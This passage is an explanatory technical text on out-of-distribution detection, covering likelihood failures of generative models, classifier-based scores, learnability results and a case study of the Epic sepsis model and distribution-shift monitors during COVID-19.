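Nearly every trained model relies on the default assumption that new inputs will resemble its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify inputs that don't. A long-standing proposal is to train a separate generative model to estimate how probable each input is, and to reject the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it could fail completely.

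They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. They then gave it new photographs from the same collection and pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. Glow calculates a probability density p(x) for each image x, which the researchers converted to

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of values in the image, here 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colors = 3,072. A lower figure means a more likely image. The new photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore rated the house numbers as far more likely than the kind of picture it had trained on.

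A filter that rejected unlikely images would have let the house numbers through and rejected photographs of dogs first. The house numbers were visibly unfamiliar, but the score meant to detect this rated them as more likely than the dogs.

The problem also appeared with other pairs of collections. A model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, and one trained on celebrities' faces rated house numbers as more likely than faces. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. Glow gave the highest likelihood to images in which every pixel had the same color (0.589 bits per dimension). However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely than house numbers.

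### Likely but not typical

An outcome can be more likely than any other and still be unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with 10 tails is over three billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so we get exactly 10 tails 13% of the time. We would therefore be suspicious of someone who reported 100 heads.

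Images have thousands of values, so the same thing happens on a larger scale. The images a model rates most likely can be quite unlike the ones it usually produces. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which need not include the points of highest density.

House numbers have high density because they vary less than the photographs. Take a model of a single pixel value that is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s². For data with the same mean and variance v, the average log density is

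−½ log(2πs²) − v / (2s²)

which rises as v falls. Data that stay close to the mean therefore score higher than the data the model trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two collections have roughly the same mean pixel values but that the house numbers have the smaller variance, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Turning images greyer, which also reduces their variance, made the model rate them as more likely.

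For a simplified version of Glow, they estimated the house numbers' advantage in average log density as

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers are the differences in variance between the photographs and the house numbers, one for each color channel. The αs depend on the trained weights, and σ² is a variance built into the model. Better training would change the αs but wouldn't reverse the result, because their squares can't be negative. The formula is an approximation, but the simplified model did assign higher likelihoods to the house numbers in tests.

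### Repairing the likelihood

If the trouble is that unfamiliar images can be too likely, an obvious repair is to set an upper limit as well as a lower one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test along these lines. In simplified form, it flags an input when

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the model's average value of −log p(x) on familiar data and ε is a tolerance. This worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed. But it can't detect an unfamiliar image whose likelihood happens to be ordinary. Since greyer images are more likely, someone could probably defeat the test by raising the contrast of the house numbers until their likelihood matched that of the photographs.

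Another repair compares two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses the score

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

where the background model trains on randomly altered copies of the data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* relies on the idea that both models learn general statistics, such as how common each letter is in a DNA sequence, and that these cancel out. On DNA, the score reached an AUROC of 0.755. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection worked better for organisms that were genetically more distant from those in the training data.

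A compression program can take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that simple images get high likelihoods just because they are simple. They subtract an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its compressed size L(x) in bits:

score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

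A high score means that the model did badly for an image of that complexity. Suppose a compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for the photographs and 2.5 for the house numbers (both figures are invented). The scores are then 3.464 − 4.5 = −1.04 and 2.389 − 2.5 = −0.11, so the house numbers are correctly rated as more unfamiliar. Serrà and colleagues found that the corrected score matched or beat existing methods on a wide range of data.

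None of these repairs fully solved the problem. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on altered inputs fail on some datasets. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same weakness in diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, whose likelihoods are also strongly affected by an image's complexity.

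Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more basic reason for the difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

[p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [share of unfamiliar inputs / share of familiar inputs]

A generative model estimates only p(x | familiar). The background model and the compressor are in effect guesses at p(x | unfamiliar), and they help detect unfamiliar inputs when those guesses are good.

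Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a curve of the same width centered on 2. Given one number of each kind, a perfect model of the familiar numbers ranks the pair correctly about 86% of the time. It makes some of its errors because it scores −2 as just as unusual as 2. A badly wrong model, centered far below zero, gets about 92% because it scores larger numbers as more unusual, which is the best possible rule here. In an experiment on image data, they deliberately made a generative model fit the familiar data worse, and its detection of unfamiliar data steadily improved.

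### Four scores for classifiers

Many detectors don't use a generative model. They start from a classifier that is already in use and calculate a score from its output or internal state. For each class c, a classifier produces a number f_c called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(f_c) / Σ e^(f_j)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max p_c, which is the classifier's confidence in its answer. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues report that this 2016 method is still highly competitive.

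Softmax discards some information, however. Suppose one input gives the logits (10, 0, 0) and another gives (5, −5, −5). The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each logit, and softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the classifier is 99.99% confident both times. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ e^(f_c)

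The energies are about −10 and −5. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the second input looks less familiar. In a real example from the paper, a familiar image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The usual training loss also depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is identical for the two sets of logits above. Nothing in the loss therefore guarantees that familiar inputs will have low energy, although *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the energy paper with showing that training pushes in this direction. Developers can make the gap explicit by fine-tuning the classifier with an added penalty:

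max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, explains that this method penalizes familiar inputs with energy above m_in and unfamiliar ones with energy below m_out. But unlike the plain energy score, the method requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The other two scores use the classifier's feature vector z, the list of numbers in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far z is from the nearest class:

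M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 9 and 1, and the class average is (0, 0). The point (3, 0) then scores 9/9 = 1, while (0, 3) scores 9/1 = 9, although both points are 3 units from the average.

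This works well when unfamiliar images differ greatly from the training data, as house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs. According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), it often fails when the two are similar in meaning. The fix subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, so that the score reflects only what is unusual relative to the classes. In later tests by Li and colleagues, this helped one family of image classifiers but made little difference or did harm in another.

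Nearest-neighbor distance doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average. Its score is

d_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. If a class consists of two clusters at −5 and 5, its average is 0, where there are no training examples. The Mahalanobis score rates an input at 0 as perfectly normal, while the nearest-neighbor score puts it 5 units from anything familiar. The cost is that the system has to store the training features and search them for every input.

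These scores can disagree. The softmax score would not flag the logistic model's penguin from the first section as unfamiliar, but a distance measured on the raw inputs would.

### Why most alarms are false

Each score needs a threshold, and a threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of abnormal inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

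| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. If every alarm stops a machine or calls a person, people will soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off. To make half the alarms real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 normal input in 1,000 while still catching 95% of the abnormal ones. If 1 input in 10 were abnormal, the original detector would be quite useful, since 68% of its alarms would be real.

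Published results usually don't reveal this problem. As Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out, AUROC doesn't depend on what share of inputs is unfamiliar. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a developer who wants to know how many alarms will be false also needs an estimate of that share. (Monitors that pool many inputs can pick up a rise in the rate of alarms even when most single alarms are false.)

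### What a detector can learn from familiar data

A detector normally trains only on familiar inputs, so it has to generalize to things it has never seen. An earlier paper by the same group, which won an outstanding paper award at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, asked when this is possible. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define the risk of a detector as

risk = (1 − α) × error on familiar inputs + α × error on unfamiliar inputs

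where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable risk in every situation in the set.

If the set includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a quarter of the familiar inputs look exactly like a quarter of the unfamiliar ones, and let α be the fraction of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Accepting the ambiguous inputs produces an error rate of α/4, and refusing them produces one of (1 − α)/4, so a detector should accept them only if α is below one half. The training data contains only familiar examples, which give no information about α, so no amount of it can show which choice is right.

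Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the detector's flexibility is limited in a way that would normally guarantee successful learning. Intuitively, any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar input could lie in one of them. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so meeting it helps little in practice.

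Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to detect unfamiliar inputs in every situation. They also prove that detection can be learned in some narrower sets of situations, and argue that it can be learned when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They strengthen the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough even with unlimited flexibility and no fixed limit on the number of training examples. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from all the familiar ones, a simple rule works: accept an input if it is within τ of a training example, and otherwise flag it. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms approach zero as training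 examples fill the space. It is the nearest-neighbor detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theorem gives a justification for that method.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. But a developer rarely knows τ. The distance must also separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and a distance based on a classifier's features may not do so.

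### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost completely overlapped. The CoinRun agent may have missed the coin for a similar reason.

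They argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach. We want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but softmax and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual. Photographs with several correct labels, such as a picture of both a dog and a ball, make a classifier unsure even though they come from the same collection as its training data. A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. Pictures of striped textures could be told apart from familiar images no better than chance.

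Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the logit-based methods, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average. In the base-rate example, such a detector would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 abnormal inputs, and under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

They also tested the usual remedies:

- A larger model helps, but slowly. They trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features to find the best result that any distance score could hope for. Even with the largest model, DINOv2, which trained on internet-scale data, this ideal detector had an error of over 5% on a difficult collection, and real detectors did considerably worse.
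- Training on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection on most collections. But it cut the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, which it should have recognized.
- An extra "none of these" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "none of these", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
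- Methods that measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters became worse at detection as the familiar training data grew, because more data make the parameters more certain.

The second result reflects a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying them correctly. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images will look different, but a good classifier should still diagnose them correctly. An OOD detector that flagged every image from the new scanner would be accurate, but useless to the doctors. The ringed sparrow in the first section raised the same problem.

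This also suggests the best reply to Li and colleagues, which is that users mostly want to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and a classifier's uncertainty is quite relevant to that. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found that errors tend to occur where a generative model assigns low probability to the classifier's features. They used this to detect likely mistakes on both ordinary test images and unfamiliar ones.

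Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report look less serious from this point of view. In a test on text, they trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and over 95% of the examples from a different collection, SNLI, passed as familiar. But SNLI has the same task with the same three answers, so the model may well have judged many of those examples correctly, in which case there was no reason to flag them.

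The reply doesn't help with the dog that the classifier calls a cat. The dog is unfamiliar and the answer is wrong, but the features give almost no sign of either. Li and colleagues therefore have a good case that a classifier's own scores can't guarantee detection, but not that the scores are useless. They propose estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution instead, but this requires assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and the results of Fang and colleagues imply that no set of assumptions will suit every situation.

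### Detectors for language models

A language model that writes summaries has no fixed list of classes, so many of these scores don't carry over directly. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarize news articles that receives a recipe. If the system detects that the input is unfamiliar, it could tell the user that it can't produce a summary. The paper's detector uses information from the individual tokens of the text, and it improved detection for summarization and translation.

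The training data in that example have a clear boundary, but it is much harder to say what is unfamiliar to a general chatbot trained on a large part of the internet. Much of the recent work therefore uses ideas from OOD detection to look for false answers instead. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat choosing the next token as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. They adapted OOD scores to this setting, and the scores accurately detected hallucinations in reasoning tasks from a single sampled answer, without extra training.

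Vision-language models can also be tested on either detecting unfamiliar inputs or handling them well. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle them by asking questions of increasing difficulty about unfamiliar images. A model that scores highly can handle these images but may not recognize that they are unusual.

Access to the model's internal state can also be a problem. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids internal signals because many companies don't expose them and because they can take a lot of computation even in open models. Leaving them out may make little difference to detection. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added the model's hidden states to a strong detector built from information available in the output. AUROC rose by only about 0.004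 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Most of what the hidden states revealed about errors in these experiments was already available from the output, although hidden states can look impressive when researchers test them alone.

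## A sepsis alarm in the pandemic, and how deployed models are monitored

A detector that checks one input at a time can miss a change that is visible only across many inputs. In spring 2020, American hospitals admitted large numbers of COVID-19 patients, many of whom had a fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing. A single patient with these signs doesn't stand out from a model's training records, because people with bacterial infections have them too.

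Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model comes with record-keeping software from Epic Systems. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites a statement by the company's chief executive that Epic serves 54% of US patients. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, the same type of model as the one that predicted whether animals fly. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who heads a University of Michigan committee that oversees such models, describes the score in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan's hospital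 alerted staff when the score reached 6.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The default in this case was that a certain combination of vital signs and test results points to bacterial sepsis. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". (Dataset shift is their term for a distribution shift that makes a model perform worse.)

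Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 patients with a particular set of vital signs have bacterial sepsis. The hospital then admits another 100 patients with the same signs, all of whom have COVID-19 and only 4 of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The true share across all 200 patients falls to 12%, but the model's estimate stays at 20% because Epic fitted the model before COVID-19 existed.

Three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 admission, nurses reported too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital paused them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They counted at most one alert per patient per day at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and used a threshold of 6 at every hospital.

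| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from newly admitted patients who were sicker than usual, from COVID-19, or from both.

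Even without a new disease, a sicker group of patients could also have made the model less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

It is less clear how many of the additional alerts were false. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no error rate, and the 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that, at five Massachusetts hospitals, 28.2% of admissions with a positive test involved sepsis associated with the virus. In the first months of the study, a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died.

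An alert for one of these patients is correct if the model's task is to find sepsis of any kind. It may still mislead staff because, as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Part of the failed default was therefore in the hospital's procedures, not the model. Whether the pandemic caused a concept shift also depends on how the model's task is defined. The link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed a lot, but the link between fever and sepsis of any kind may have changed much less.

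### A weak model before the pandemic

The model already performed badly at Michigan before anyone there had COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) and produced alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis.

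Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a special team that checks many patients. Epic said ordinary doctors and nurses would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms. But the model missed two thirds of the cases even at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

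Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. The number is correct, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. At that rate, pausing the alerts meant that Michigan missed the chance to find roughly 17 such patients a month.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on too imprecise.

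The model's predictions may have partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe them because they suspect an infection. Michigan researchers later found that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. In two county emergency departments in 2023, its median warning time was zero minutes, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

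### Later versions

In 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model. It uses decision trees instead of logistic regression, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions at four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used data from 31,951 hospital stays.

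| Study | Version | AUROC | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

(The studies used different thresholds, so the last column is only a rough comparison.)

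Version 2 is clearly better, and it beat version 1 at all four sites in the direct comparison. But the table's figures are based on one score per hospital stay, even though a patient may receive hundreds. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated every score separately, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

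All four sites, including Michigan, used version 1 for alerts until they introduced version 2. Michigan must therefore have turned the alerts back on after April 2020. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

None of these studies shows how well version 2 would perform if another new disease appeared. Dutta and colleagues found no week-to-week decline in its performance, but they followed it for less than six months in 2024, when nothing comparable to spring 2020 happened. Training on a hospital's own patients makes the model's defaults fit that hospital better, but the training data can't include patients with a disease that doesn't exist yet.

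### Who noticed, and from what evidence

Nurses noticed the problem first, because they were getting more alerts than they could handle. No one had measured an increase in the error rate. The hospital's committee considered the nurses' reports together with the common knowledge that a new disease was filling the wards. This gave the hospital reason to doubt the model's default assumptions, but the model kept running as before, so the hospital turned off the alerts as a fallback.

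Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, recommend making such reports routine. Clinicians should tell the committee when predictions disagree with their own judgment, and the committee should monitor accuracy and let them know what it did about each report. Their checklist divides the causes of dataset shift into three groups:

- Changes in technology, such as a software update that alters how the hospital records a variable.
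- Changes in population or setting, such as a new disease. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity, missed the swine flu epidemic.
- Changes in behavior. When hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, they recorded more diagnoses of it.

Relying on staff to report the problem worked at Michigan because the failure produced more alerts. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and overworked nurses would have had little reason to complain.

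An automatic count would have detected a change in either direction. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the average hospital in the 24-hospital study went from about 40 alerts a day among 423 patients to 57 among 276. The difference is roughly four standard errors, so even one day's figures would have shown a change. This comparison is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Researchers have developed many such tests for more complex data, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods for detecting dataset shift in *Failing Loudly* (2019).

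The harder problem is deciding whether a change does any harm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that engineers often track changes in the inputs instead of measuring performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. They do this because the correct labels often arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

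### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal a pure concept shift

A monitor that never receives labels has a limit that no better algorithm can remove. Let P be the distribution of the data before a change and Q the distribution after it. In a pure concept shift, Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x), but the inputs keep the same distribution:

Q(x) = P(x)

Q(alarm) = P(alarm), for any alarm calculated only from inputs x₁, …, xₙ

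The second line follows from the first because an alarm that depends only on the inputs has the same chance of going off if the inputs have the same distribution. This includes alarms that use the model's predictions and confidence, since these are calculated from the inputs. If such an alarm goes off on 5% of normal days, it will go off on 5% of days after the shift, so it can't help detect the shift.

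The concept shift in spring 2020 came with a change in the hospitals' patients and a rise in the scores, so a monitor without labels could have detected a change. But the part of a change that shows up in the inputs isn't necessarily the part that makes the predictions wrong.

Three recent methods deal with this limit in different ways. They were tested on other data, so what follows about the Epic model is inference, which is common in this field. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, which simulated shifts in a large collection of retinal images, recommends further testing on shifts that have occurred in a deployed system.

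### Measuring disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm when a shift in the data makes a model worse, but not when the shift is harmless. D3M uses no labels after deployment. It compares the model's predictions with alternative predictions that are also plausible given the training data. If the training data clearly determine the answer for an input, the alternatives should mostly agree with the model. More disagreement suggests that the model is being used on cases its training didn't prepare it for.

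D3M has three steps:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input instead of a single output. The model's normal prediction is based on the average.
2. **Calibrate.** The program draws a batch of m familiar inputs that weren't used for training. It samples K alternative sets of predictions for the batch and calculates how often each set disagrees with the model. It keeps the highest of these K rates, φ, and repeats the process for many batches.
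3. **Deploy.** The program calculates φ in the same way for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the familiar values, where α is the chosen rate of false alarms.

For the k-th set of predictions, the disagreement rate is

DisRate(k) = (number of inputs where alternative k differs from the model) / m

Suppose each batch has 50 patients and only 10% of familiar batches reach a φ of 16%. With α = 0.10, a new batch in which one alternative differs from the model on 9 patients (18%) would trigger the alarm.

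If nothing has changed, the alarm goes off in a share α of batches. Under further assumptions about the shift and the true labels, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful changes and resists flagging harmless ones. They only consider cases where the distribution of inputs changes, which excludes pure concept shift.

On three datasets where a shift was known to reduce accuracy, D3M detected the shift from batches of 50 inputs in 69% of tests for heart disease records, 74% for everyday photographs and 99% for tissue images from different hospitals. An earlier method called Detectron detected the shift in 82%, 83% and 96% of tests, but it needs access to the training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to keep using. D3M was also less consistent, and its result for heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

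The most relevant test used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing numbers of older patients, accuracy fell sharply. All the methods detected this drop, so D3M's main advantage here was that it raised fewer false alarms than other methods when accuracy held steady.

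D3M would probably have raised an alarm about the Epic model in spring 2020, because of rising scores rather than the new meaning of fevers. D3M samples each alternative prediction at random according to the model's own probabilities. For a patient with a 4% chance of sepsis, the normal prediction is "no sepsis", and about 4% of the sampled predictions disagree. At 12%, about 12% disagree. The method can rescale the probabilities, which changes these figures but not their order. For patients with scores below 50, disagreement therefore rises whenever scores rise.

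The alarm would have reflected the same increase that the nurses noticed. It would also have gone off if the patients were just sicker and every score was accurate. If COVID-19 had given patients wrongly low scores, disagreement would have fallen and D3M would not have gone off. All the alternative models come from the same training data, so they share its default assumptions.

### Adding a few true labels

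Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that monitors without labels rely on assumptions about calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. These assumptions are hard to check, and a new disease can make them false. PPRM, the method they propose, requires some true labels at every step but makes no assumption about the kind of shift.

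The method tracks risk, which is the model's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. With the simplest loss, this is its error rate. A second model, or the monitored model itself, predicts labels for the many inputs that have none. PPRM then estimates the current risk as

η × A + (B − η × C)

- A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, judged by the predicted labels.
- B is the average loss on the labelled inputs, judged by the true labels.
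- C is the average loss on those same labelled inputs, judged by the predicted labels.

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the predicted labels. Suppose η = 1 and the model's error rate for 1,000 unlabelled patients is 10% by the predicted labels. For another 50 patients, doctors have established the true diagnosis. The model's error rate for them is 24% by the true labels but 12% by the predicted ones. The estimate is then 10 + (24 − 12) = 22%. The term in brackets adds the 12 percentage points by which the predicted labels underestimated the error rate among the 50 patients.

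Even very bad predicted labels don't bias the estimate, because A and C measure the same thing on two samples from the same population. On average they cancel and leave the true risk. Good predicted labels make the estimate less noisy, because A comes from a large sample. PPRM sets η from earlier data, so it relies less on the predictions if they have been poor.

The alarm goes off when

L_t > U₀ + ε

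where L_t is a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began, U₀ is an upper bound on the risk under normal conditions, and ε is the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate. The bounds allow for chance. They also have to allow for repeated checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 100 independent days, has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one false alarm. PPRM's lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit δ, however often the hospital checks. The proof needs no assumption about how good the predicted labels are.

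In most of the experiments, δ was 0.25, a fairly generous allowance for false alarms. Each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. When the researchers gradually added noise to images, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760 and a method that used only the true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a small language model that answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, PPRM raised the alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 530. The predicted labels shortened the delay modestly in both tests, but most of it remained.

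Some of that delay comes from averaging the risk over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 500 days and 30% after that, and the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The average takes 167 days after the change to pass 15%, even if the hospital knows every error rate exactly. By comparison, Michigan paused its alerts within four weeks. The hospital could restart the monitor every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

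PPRM uses current diagnoses, so it could in principle have detected a change in the meaning of a fever, which the other two methods can't. But that depends on how the hospital defines sepsis. A widely used definition, Sepsis-3, counts a patient as having sepsis if their organs deteriorate around the time of a suspected infection. Studies that apply it automatically infer the suspicion from a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics. A prediction of sepsis for a COVID-19 patient who received both could then count as correct, even if the patient had no bacterial infection. To detect the failure that Finlayson and colleagues describe, doctors would have had to review a random sample of cases and record whether each patient had a bacterial infection. In April 2020, few hospitals had doctors to spare for this.

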